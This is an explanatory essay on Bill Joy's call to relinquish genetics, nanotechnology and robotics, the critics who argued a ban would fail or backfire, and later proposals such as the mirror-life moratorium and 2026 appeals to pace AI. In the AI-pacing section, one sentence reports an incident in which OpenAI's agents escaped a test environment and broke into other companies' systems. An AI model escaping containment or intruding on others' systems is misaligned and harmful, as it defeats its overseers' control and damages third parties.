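# Arguments that relinquishing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would fail and make catastrophic misuse more likely

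## The technologies and the proposal to relinquish them

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could lead to human extinction, and that people should stop developing the most dangerous parts of them, a step he called "relinquishment". Critics replied that nobody could enforce such a ban, and some added that attempting one would leave the technologies with the people most likely to misuse them. People have made the same argument against later proposals to halt or slow particular technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI).

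Joy's software grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he had a part in the programming language Java. Walker notes in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that President Clinton made Joy co-chairman of a committee that advised the White House on computing in 1997. Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines.

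### What Joy meant by GNR

Joy used "genetics" to mean genetic engineering, the deliberate alteration of the genes of plants, animals, microbes or people. He granted that it promised better crops and cures for many diseases, and he worried in passing that it might split humanity into unequal species. His main concern was that it would give armies, careless laboratories and terrorists the power to build and release a contagious disease, as a molecular biologist does in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* after the murder of his family drives him mad.

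Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Joy's understanding of it came from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* described manipulating matter atom by atom with "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost any product cheaply. Assemblers that could build more assemblers would multiply. Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that enthusiasts nicknamed the "gray goo problem". Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely to come within twenty years.

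He included AI in robotics. He expected new molecular electronics to keep chips improving for another thirty years, so that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that it was only a small step from there to a robot that makes improved copies of itself.

### Why he set GNR apart from nuclear weapons

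Joy worried most about the ability of these technologies to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a single engineered microbe or self-copying machine can multiply into millions after its release. He knew a mild form of the problem from computer networks, where a program that copies itself out of control can at worst bring down a machine or a network. In the physical world, the same process would damage living things.

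GNR also differed in what a builder would need. A nuclear weapon takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes also tended to need large-scale activity. GNR would need neither large plants nor rare materials, and anyone who had the necessary knowledge could copy it. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," wrote Joy, who coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" to mark the difference.

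If knowledge is enough, small groups and even individuals can do what once required a state. Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a seventeen-year bombing campaign and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

Joy also described a difference that mattered more for controlling the danger than for its size. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, while companies were almost alone in developing GNR, which they intended to sell. Civil and military nuclear work were reasonably easy to tell apart, but Joy saw no such distinction in GNR.

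The contrast is clearer for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because natural pathogens already copy themselves. Joy grouped biological weapons with the older, state-run kind, yet the genetic disaster he feared most would also be caused by a biological weapon. The record of biological weapons control matters so much in the dispute because it is the precedent closest to what he wanted to prevent.

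### Where the three technologies stand in late 2026

Gene editing is now an ordinary laboratory method, and companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends them. Gene editing is also used in medicine. In November 2023, British regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders that uses CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place. According to Bone (2026), in *MHRA extends approval for gene-editing therapy to patients aged five years*, they have now extended the approval from patients aged twelve and over to children as young as five. CRISPR Therapeutics (2026), which helped to develop Casgevy, reports that by its own count the treatment is approved in 39 countries and more than 750 patients have begun it, which is still a small number. Casgevy changes only a patient's blood-forming cells, so patients don't pass the change on to their children.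 Building a plague would take other skills, so the number of patients treated doesn't show how hard that would be.

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine. When Joy's essay appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* described most practical uses of nanotechnology as unproved and its grand applications as possibly decades away, "if at all". The twenty years Joy gave for an assembler ended in 2020 without one. The products now called nanotechnology are more modest and include new materials, finer circuits, and tiny particles that carry drugs. CRISPR Therapeutics, for example, is developing fatty nanoparticles to carry gene-editing tools directly into the body.

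AI has advanced fastest of the three. In 2000 Joy wrote that his machines plainly could not "think". Today's AI systems hold conversations, write working software and carry out parts of scientific research. Robots that build robots unaided do not exist, so progress in what he called robotics has been mainly in software.

AI fits Joy's description only partly. Training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, so only a few companies and governments can do it. At that stage AI resembles nuclear technology more than Joy expected, because it depends on large facilities and scarce materials. Once trained, however, a model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and running it takes far less equipment than training it. A ban on training and a ban on possession would therefore pose quite different enforcement problems.

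### Relinquishment and related terms

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Relinquishment covers research as well as products. His example was the 1969 decision by the United States to stop developing biological weapons, which it made alone and without preconditions.

Joy did not list what he wanted people to give up. Relinquishment could mean banning all genetic engineering, which would close an industry, or banning only work that makes influenza more contagious, which would stop a handful of projects. Kurzweil's reply to Joy used the term "fine-grained relinquishment" for giving up specific dangerous applications while the wider field continues. For example, a laboratory might edit genes to treat disease but refuse to make a virus spread more easily.

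A moratorium halts work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No one permanently renounced the experiments, and most of the work went ahead under safety rules after scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February to assess the hazards.

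Arms control means agreements between states that limit weapons or their development. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Paul Warnke, a former director of the American arms control agency, told the Los Angeles Times that such agreements go against nature because they require countries "to tear down what they have built up". Joy instead proposed stopping before there was anything to tear down. Governments would not have to scrap weapons they owned, but they would have to act on a forecast, without an existing weapon to frighten them.

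Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Nuclear explosions release radioactivity that instruments can detect from far away, which helped governments monitor one another's tests. Some agreements do not provide for checks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing body of inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A machine that assembles DNA, for example, can help someone make a vaccine or rebuild a dangerous virus. This makes verification hard, because an inspector who finds such a machine learns very little about its owner's purpose. The biological weapons treaty permits defensive research, and the Los Angeles Times pointed out that nearly all of this work looks the same whether its aim is defence or attack.

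Joy acknowledged that verification becomes more difficult as forbidden activity becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate activity. He wrote that GNR would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on a scale never attempted. Inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would take an oath modelled on that of doctors and report colleagues who broke it. Joy conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy. The biological weapons convention was an odd model for this regime because it had no inspectors.

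### Gregory Stock and the letters to *Wired*

*Wired* gave replies to Joy's essay about ten pages of its July 2000 issue. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to an online mailing list whose members had already criticised Joy harshly, counted 85 readers and reported with disappointment that most were favourable. Scott McNealy, the head of Joy's company, and Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, both wrote letters welcoming the essay. Magazines choose which letters to print, so the balance does not measure opinion in the field. The Los Angeles Times had reported in April that most industry leaders politely dismissed the proposal as hysterical pessimism.

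Some correspondents disputed Joy's forecast but did not address relinquishment. Davies, in *Letters to the Editor*, objected that much advanced AI research did not even strain the computers of the day, and that the bottleneck was people's poor understanding of intelligence. Others accepted relinquishment in part. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed, if at all, over how narrow it should be, and that narrow relinquishment would allow time to develop defences. The novelist Vernor Vinge liked this framing but warned about bans that can be enforced only with the forbidden technology, such as a ban on advanced surveillance robots that only such robots could police.

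Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who directed the Program on Medicine, Technology and Society at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote against relinquishment. He was already a prominent advocate of human genetic engineering. In 1998 he had organised a conference at UCLA on altering the human germline, the genetic material that parents pass to their children, when few scientists would discuss the subject in public. His book *Redesigning Humans* followed in 2002. He told Guldberg (2002), in the interview *Taking Stock*, that regulation should answer concrete problems rather than abstract ones, and that he feared medicine would move too slowly, not too fast.

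Stock and Joy often meant different things by genetics. Stock was concerned with what parents and patients may choose for themselves. *The clone wars*, an online debate in March 2002 between Stock and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, was about how far governments should regulate such choices. Fukuyama wanted strict rules. Stock said that the coming reproductive technologies are "not like nuclear weapons", which can kill many bystanders at once, so society could wait for real problems to appear before acting. That argument is reasonable for embryo screening, but it does not apply to a contagious weapon, where the first real problem might be an epidemic. Stock's case for genetic choice and the case against relinquishing GNR therefore have to be argued separately.

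### Three claims about bans

In a letter quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil warned that abandoning broad areas of technology would only push them underground, and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would then hold all the expertise. He treats these two claims as one, but each needs its own evidence, as does a third that critics of relinquishment commonly add, that states would never agree to a ban.

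Past negotiations provide evidence on whether states could agree on a ban. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, which never adopted it. However, a great many governments did sign the biological and chemical weapons treaties. States could fail to agree without anyone cheating, since there is nothing to evade if no ban exists, and if only some countries adopt one, the rest can continue developing the technologies openly.

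The claim that people would evade a ban concerns what they would do after it was signed. The Los Angeles Times gave evidence of such evasion when it observed that Iraq and the Soviet Union had ignored their obligations under the biological weapons treaty. A few proven violations show that evasion is possible, but not how much work went on in secret, how good it was, or how much more there would have been without the treaty.

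The backfire claim, the strongest of the three, holds that a ban raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. It requires more than a rise in rogue groups' share of the expertise. Suppose that a hundred groups work on a dangerous technique and that five of them would misuse it. A ban stops the other ninety-five, and the five carry on in secret. The ban has failed to stop everyone, and the rogue groups' share of the field has risen from a twentieth to the whole. But the same five groups existed before the ban, so the danger they pose has so far stayed the same, and the risk of an accident in the other ninety-five laboratories has gone.

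The total risk rises only if the ban changes something else. Perhaps the ninety-five were building the defences, or would have noticed what the five were doing. Perhaps secrecy frees the five from safety rules they would otherwise have followed. But the ban also hinders the five, because groups in hiding lose published results, trained recruits and easy access to equipment. Anyone who argues that relinquishment would backfire has to show that the harmful effects are real and that they outweigh these losses.

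## The case for giving up or limiting dangerous technologies

In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, Joy gave a brief version of the argument for relinquishment to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him, in October 1999. His *Wired* essay expanded the argument a few months later and made it famous. In the essay, Joy considered ways people might keep genetics, nanotechnology and robotics and still be safe, rejected each of them, and was left with giving up the most dangerous work as the only remaining option.

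### Why Joy ruled out the alternatives

Joy rejected the first alternative, defence. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on the Reagan administration's plan in the 1980s for a shield against Soviet missiles. Clarke thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would destroy dangerous replicators, acting as a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He expected similar trouble with shields against engineered diseases and robots. He thought that the shields would not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were supposed to stop.

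Joy argued more generally in his interview with Walker that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to stop every method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Defending people against all possible viruses would take a perfect immune system, which he considered impossible. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he compared the attacker to a burglar who walks down a street looking for the one house with a broken alarm, while the householder needs an alarm that always works.

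Joy also thought that one failure could be final. He told Salon that a nuclear war might leave a winner and would not end all life, but that nobody could recall a deadly machine or organism that copies itself. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, as they have with bridges and aircraft, but they can do this only if people survive those failures. Joy did not expect much warning either. The atomic bomb had required a large, hard final step, whereas a self-copying machine or microbe might arrive as suddenly as the first cloned mammal had, so people had to decide beforehand. The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb, had continued after Germany's defeat removed its original purpose, and Joy took this as a sign of how hard it is to stop such work once it has momentum.

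Some of Joy's contemporaries suggested settling other planets as insurance. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and whether the settlers would simply take the danger with them.

Joy relied on other people's estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of coming through. Both figures are personal judgements, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Joy's argument requires only a chance large enough to take seriously, because the loss would be total. But someone could use the same reasoning to demand a halt to almost anything that could conceivably lead to disaster.

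Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pressed this point in a reply excerpted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Dertouzos argued that people still cannot agree whether cars have done more good than harm, so they cannot decide in advance which inventions to forgo. He wanted to wait until the fears were based on more than imagination. Like Stock's advice to wait for real problems, this is a poor rule for contagious weapons, and natural epidemics that killed millions are already evidence of the danger. Dertouzos's objection is much stronger against a ban on assemblers, which may turn out to be impossible to build.

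Joy's process of elimination also holds defence and relinquishment to different standards. He rejected defence because it would have to be perfect, but a single laboratory that ignored a ban could also release a plague. Neither has to be perfect to be useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of a hundred laboratories has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If ninety-five laboratories stop work, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. Over fifty years, the risk from the remaining five would still be about 22 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent for all hundred.

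With these numbers, a ban with a few violators would greatly delay a catastrophe but not prevent one permanently. A defence that stopped 19 out of 20 catastrophes would do equally well. The calculation also assumes that laboratories that would obey a ban are as dangerous as those that would break it. That is reasonable for accidents but not for deliberate attacks, because the violators may account for most of the danger even before a ban.

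The last step in Joy's argument was to decide what to limit. He told Salon that if individuals cannot be free to use such powerful things, society must restrict their actions, the information or the tools. In his essay he chose information, because he believed that computers would soon let anyone design a disease. He gave less attention to tools, but controlling them now looks more promising than he expected. A person who has the sequence of a virus still needs a machine to make the DNA, and a company that wants to train a leading AI system still needs many thousands of chips.

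### The precedent, the inspectors and the oath

Joy's main evidence that a country can give up a dangerous technology was President Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme. In Joy's account, the weapons took an enormous effort to create, but other countries and terrorist groups could then easily copy them, so the United States was safer not developing them. This reasoning does not depend on trusting rivals to stop, because even if they keep working, the leading country benefits from not producing designs that they can steal.

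However, this precedent is narrower than the proposal. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept research on vaccines and other defences, so American biologists kept studying dangerous microbes. The country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and no company lost a profitable product. The precedent is good evidence that a government may give up a particular application when it sees an advantage in doing so, but weak evidence that governments and companies would give up a line of research that promises cures and profits.

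Joy saw the biological and chemical weapons conventions as the first steps in a "habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", and hoped nuclear weapons would be next. He argued that cutting the world's nuclear arsenal to a hundred warheads would be much easier than abolishing it and would still remove the threat of extinction.

For verification, he wanted to build on the work done for these treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the fuller model. Governments declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals, inspectors from an international organisation visit them, and any member can request an inspection of another at short notice. A GNR version would need a comparable list. For genetics, it might contain the DNA sequences of dangerous viruses, which inspectors could look for in the records of companies that make DNA. A list for AI would be harder to draw up, because a forbidden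 program may look much like a permitted one.

Inspectors cannot visit every laboratory, so Joy also relied on the people who work in them. He cited Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist who had called on all scientists to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed a scientists' oath of the sort Joy wanted. Those who take it vow to practise their profession "with conscience and dignity". An oath can be useful where a secret project employs many people, because any one of them may report it, but it does nothing to stop someone who works alone or means to do harm.

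Joy gave different answers about whom he feared most. In the Salon interview he said he worried about "crazy people" who might get the same abilities as commercial companies, not about the companies themselves. He told Walker, also in 2000, that a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result concerned him more than a film villain. The two threats call for different remedies, because oaths, inspections and legal liability can all influence a business, but only control over information and equipment is likely to help much against a determined individual.

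Joy suggested to Salon that the government could grant patents without publishing them. A company studying a virus could then keep its rights to a cure while the details stayed secret. Joy admitted that he did not know how anyone could enforce a secret patent, and that the idea might make the situation worse.

### How Joy's view changed

By the autumn of 2000 Joy was denying that he wanted to ban research. According to a *Wired* news report in the Foresight Institute's digest, he told the Pop!Tech conference that some people had misinterpreted him and that he was simply calling for a return to common sense. This is difficult to reconcile with his essay, which called for limits on research itself, or with what he said the following February at a forum in Grace Cathedral, San Francisco. Scheinin (2001) reported in *Guiding Science* that Joy suggested at the forum that perhaps science should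 stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy might save a child from incurable cancer.

The other speakers at the forum objected strongly. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people wanted to give up understanding the human genome because of a speculative theory about sinister behaviour. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, told Joy she would close her laboratory if he shut Sun, since robotics depended on the fast computers he had helped to make. Her challenge raised the practical problem of how far back along the supply chain any broad ban should reach.

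At the same forum, Joy proposed three measures short of a ban. Scientists would take an oath, companies would include the cost of possible disasters in their accounts, and society would limit free speech enough to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. In a debate with Kurzweil at Carnegie Mellon in 2000, he had already defended limits on what individuals may find out. Kurzweil replied that to prevent the disaster Joy feared, governments would have to stop all technological development, which would probably require militaristic state control.

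The attacks of September 2001 changed Joy's emphasis. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) asked him whether he had become more worried since the essay. Joy answered that the technologies would keep advancing unless people intervened, and that he wanted "to give the good guys a head start". He did not say what the head start should consist of. He also said that he stood by everything he had written and that the problem was now how to set limits rather than how to go faster, although the head-start remark on its own sounds like the stay-ahead policy.

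By then Joy also said that scientific communities should police themselves, with encouragement from international bodies, and that centralised government programmes, such as the Pentagon's plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism, did not work. He told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts for the book that was to follow the essay, and that he had held back the second, which was about remedies, because he was not satisfied with them.

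Joy made his most specific proposals the following year in a profile by Jon Gertner for the *New York Times Magazine*, excerpted by the Foresight Institute. He wanted businesses to buy insurance against catastrophe if their peers considered their research risky. Insurers would charge more for dangerous work, so some companies would choose safer methods and others would drop their projects. He also wanted guilds of scientists to control access to dangerous information, such as the genetic code of plague or influenza. A company might then fail because the guild refused it data, insurance cost too much, or investors became frightened.

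Joy told Reiss that investors put money into risky fields "because they don't have to pay the bill", a market fault that insurance would address. Insurance suits an accident that kills thousands better than one that kills billions, because no insurer could pay for the second and so no premium could reflect its full cost. It would also not restrain terrorists, who would not buy it. Joy's answer to them was the guilds, which could keep new information from spreading but could not take back what scientists had already published.

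A test of that idea arose in 2005, when researchers published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Joy and Kurzweil had disagreed about relinquishment, but in a joint *New York Times* article they agreed about withholding the genome. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, quotes their call for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications.

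*How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006) reported that Joy still wanted to limit access to information and technologies that would give malign individuals enormous power. Earlier that year, his venture-capital firm, Kleiner Perkins, had announced a $200 million fund for businesses working against pandemics and biological attacks. Joy was now funding the kind of defences he had dismissed in his 2000 essay, which called genetics, nanotechnology and robotics too powerful to shield against in the time available. He may not have changed his mind completely, because a vaccine company can save many lives without providing a perfect shield.

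Over six years, Joy's proposal had changed from stopping people from acquiring dangerous knowledge to controlling who may have it. If nobody sequences a virus, there is no file to steal, whereas a guild that holds the sequence can develop vaccines but needs somebody to choose its members and guard the file.

### Narrower proposals from his critics

Kurzweil (2000) published a full reply to Joy that October, arguing that these developments were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He thought giving up nanotechnology as a field was unworkable because it resulted from a general trend towards smaller products, pursued in countless separate projects, rather than from one programme that somebody could cancel. He also expected broad bans to drive work underground, and preferred fine-grained relinquishment.

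His example came from the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnologists. They would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment, and might also agree not to build self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer. If the operators turned off the signal, the machines could no longer multiply.

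An honest company has no strong reason to break such a rule, because a factory can make useful products without a machine that survives in the wild. The broadcast architecture does not help in genetics, however, because every living cell carries its own instructions. A voluntary guideline also does not stop a person who wants to cause harm. Besides such guidelines, Kurzweil wanted regulators, defences designed for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

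In its 2003 report, *The Big Down*, the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on technology and the interests of poor farmers, asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials while an open international process assessed their effects on health, the environment and society. Hughes, who opposed the idea, describes a broader demand: a moratorium on all nanotechnological research until every safety issue had been investigated and the social effects dealt with.

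The more modest version would be fairly simple to run. Regulators would keep new materials off the market until their makers had tested them, and customs officers could check imports. The immediate worry, which had little to do with gray goo, was toxic particles in products that companies were already selling. The weak point was the condition for ending the moratorium. Toxicologists can determine whether a particle damages lungs, but people may disagree indefinitely about whether a technology's social effects are acceptable. A moratorium that lasts until they agree could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

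Fukuyama proposed regulation instead of a general halt. In Reason's *Sensible Restrictions*, a reply to Stock, he wrote that he did not want to ban wide areas of future technology, and that if one proved safe, cheap, effective and highly desirable, governments could not stop it and probably should not try. He wanted regulators to assess each procedure, allow its use to treat disease, and restrict its use for enhancement. American law already handled the drug Ritalin this way. He supported an outright ban only on reproductive cloning.

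His reasons concerned children and society more than weapons. A genetic change might cause harm that did not appear for decades, when nobody could reverse it. Choices that suit each family can also add up to a public problem. Cheap scans and abortion had already led to 117 boys for every 100 girls in China, and South Korea had once reached 122. He also feared that genetic engineering might eventually divide humanity into competing kinds and weaken the basis of equal rights.

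Fukuyama argued that rules can be worth having even if some people evade them. A ban on cloning still achieves most of its purpose if a few rich people have themselves cloned abroad, just as rules against doping are worth having although some athletes break them. This is a good argument when each violation does limited harm. It is much weaker for a rule against building a contagious weapon, because a single violation could cause the disaster the rule was supposed to prevent.

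Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the danger but thought moratoria impractical because governments "cannot and will not" implement them. He proposed global regulation instead, modeled most closely on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear power and investigates countries suspected of using it as cover for weapons. New agencies would oversee genetics, nanotechnology and AI in the same way, and governments that did not comply would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

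Much of his plan concerned detection. He adopted a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to fit every DNA-making machine with an electronic locator, program it not to make dangerous sequences, and sell it only to approved laboratories. Satellites would monitor for heat from runaway nanomachines. Health agencies would watch for new epidemics, and those who already track computer viruses would also watch for software that had begun to act autonomously. National and international authorities would review some kinds of research before publication. Public funds, raised partly by taxing companies that profit from the technologies, would pay for safer designs and defences.

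Hughes acknowledged that dangerous biological work fits into a small building that inspectors may never find, and that AI research hardly needs a building. The United States and the Soviet Union had refused international inspectors unrestricted access to their biological defence laboratories, and he expected governments and companies to resist even more intrusive checks. This resistance also weakens his case against moratoria. He dismissed them because states would not agree to them, but his proposed agency would require those states to give up more secrecy and independence than most moratoria would. The advantage of his system over a ban is that members would keep the benefits of the technology, which gives them a reason to join.

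Joy's concerns were also discussed at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, where he had first raised them. The Academy's *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* describes a series of meetings in 2000 and 2001, after which a working group chose three subjects for possible further study. Two of these were how to limit the deliberate use of biotechnology to do harm and how to reduce the unintended dangers of benign work.

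### The warning against mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists applied similar reasoning to mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed throughout. In a *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, and a technical report of about 300 pages, the group warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without natural checks.

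Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it was probably at least ten years away and would take large investments. They asked that nobody create one, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that authorities not permit research with that goal and that funders not pay for it. They did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

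This is fine-grained relinquishment, and it addresses several objections to Joy's proposal. The forbidden goal is specific. The danger follows from known biology, although no one can test it fully without making the organism. Hardly anyone would lose money by stopping, and the work still needs expert teams, so funders can influence it. Some of the authors, including the American synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had hoped to build a mirror cell but gave up that aim after studying the risks.

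Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Research that could lead to mirror life is harder to judge. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make new drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also bring scientists considerably closer to creating a mirror bacterium. The original appeal has no legal force, so it depends on funders and laboratories choosing to follow it.

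### Appeals to halt or pace AI

Campaigners ask for quite different limits on AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed.

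The proposed "prohibition" is a moratorium, because it has conditions for ending. It would not restrict existing AI systems or narrower research. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, how regulators would recognise a project aimed at superintelligence before it succeeded, or what would happen to a country that refused to take part. A treaty would have to settle these questions, though a short public statement can reasonably leave them for later.

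The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July were more cautious. They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control. They thought companies and countries might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged each from slowing down alone, and the tools to slow down together did not exist. They therefore asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

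News coverage sometimes made the request sound stronger than it was. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the employees had urged the government to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately said that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the appeal and thought it succeeded largely because of this restraint, which let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the letter's authors had the political climate in mind.

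The American government was already delaying some AI products. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI postpone the full release of another. But controls on release do not stop a company from using a new model internally to develop the next one, which was the acceleration that worried the employees.

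OpenAI replied to Gold that it agreed with potentially pacing AI and hoped to contribute to government-led work, while Anthropic welcomed the agreement on tools that included "the ability to slow it". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked the change of mood to an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to control the pace to give society time to prepare. A company gives up little by making such statements until its competitors have agreed to the same limits.

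John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the appeal, wanted laboratories to begin designing the arrangements themselves before the government became involved. A letter published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all the leading laboratories to do this by immediately setting up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate together and outside parties could verify. The letter described the framework as a response to the speed of events, not as a substitute for government action.

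Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Admitting evaluators would give rivals some of the information they need to trust an agreement on pace.

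These AI proposals reverse the order of Joy's essay, which began with the decision to relinquish and left most of the work on verification for later. The employees and Amodei would first build ways to check compliance and then decide how far to slow down. Countries and companies could more easily accept a commitment if they could catch cheats, but the tools may take years to develop, and the work they were supposed to control may be finished by then.

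### How the forms of restraint compare

Some of these proposals mix several kinds of restraint. The table gives each kind in its typical form.

| Form | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad relinquishment, as in Joy's essay | Development of the most dangerous technologies, and research into the knowledge behind them | Ideally every government, company and scientist | Inspection of laboratories and computer networks, an oath, and reports by colleagues | Nothing; it is permanent unless people change their minds |
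| Moratorium, such as those on new nanomaterials or superintelligence | A class of products or research, for the time being | Everyone under the authority that declares it, or only volunteers if it has no legal force | Regulators, funders and customs officers, where the moratorium has legal or financial backing | A date, or conditions such as safety tests or scientific agreement |
| Fine-grained relinquishment, such as Kurzweil's rule on replicators or the appeal on mirror bacteria | Named designs or goals, while the wider field continues | Members of a profession and those they depend on for money; everyone, if it becomes law | Review of research proposals, checks on DNA orders, and design rules | Usually nothing, though new evidence of safety may reopen the question |
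| Verified arms control, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons and activities that a treaty defines | States that join, which must then control their own citizens and companies | Declarations, inspections and remote monitoring | Expiry, withdrawal or the collapse of the treaty |

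## The case that a ban would fail and help the worst actors

In a short letter to *Wired* in July 2000, Gregory Stock wrote that people would not agree to hold these technologies back unless a disaster came first, and that only a worldwide "intrusive totalitarian solution" could seriously delay them. Other critics of Joy added points Stock did not mention, about secret laboratories, terrorists and the need to stay ahead of rivals. The full argument against relinquishment therefore comes from several people, who did not all agree about how dangerous the technologies were.

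### What Stock argued

Stock (2002) explained his reasons at greater length in *The Last Human*, an excerpt from his book *Redesigning Humans*. He argued that the power to alter human heredity would arrive as a by-product of ordinary medicine. Doctors who treat infertility learn to handle and test embryos. By early 2001, more than five hundred gene therapy trials were under way or in review, and researchers were learning from this work how to put new genes into cells. Few of these doctors and researchers cared about redesigning humanity, but together they were working out how to do it.

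A government that wanted to prevent this would therefore have to stop the medicine too. Stock thought it would need "a research blockade of molecular genetics" or even a general retreat from technology. He compared this to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the winners of a civil war outlaw mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the previous three centuries. He did not expect either to happen without a worldwide biological catastrophe and a bloody victory for the opponents of biotechnology.

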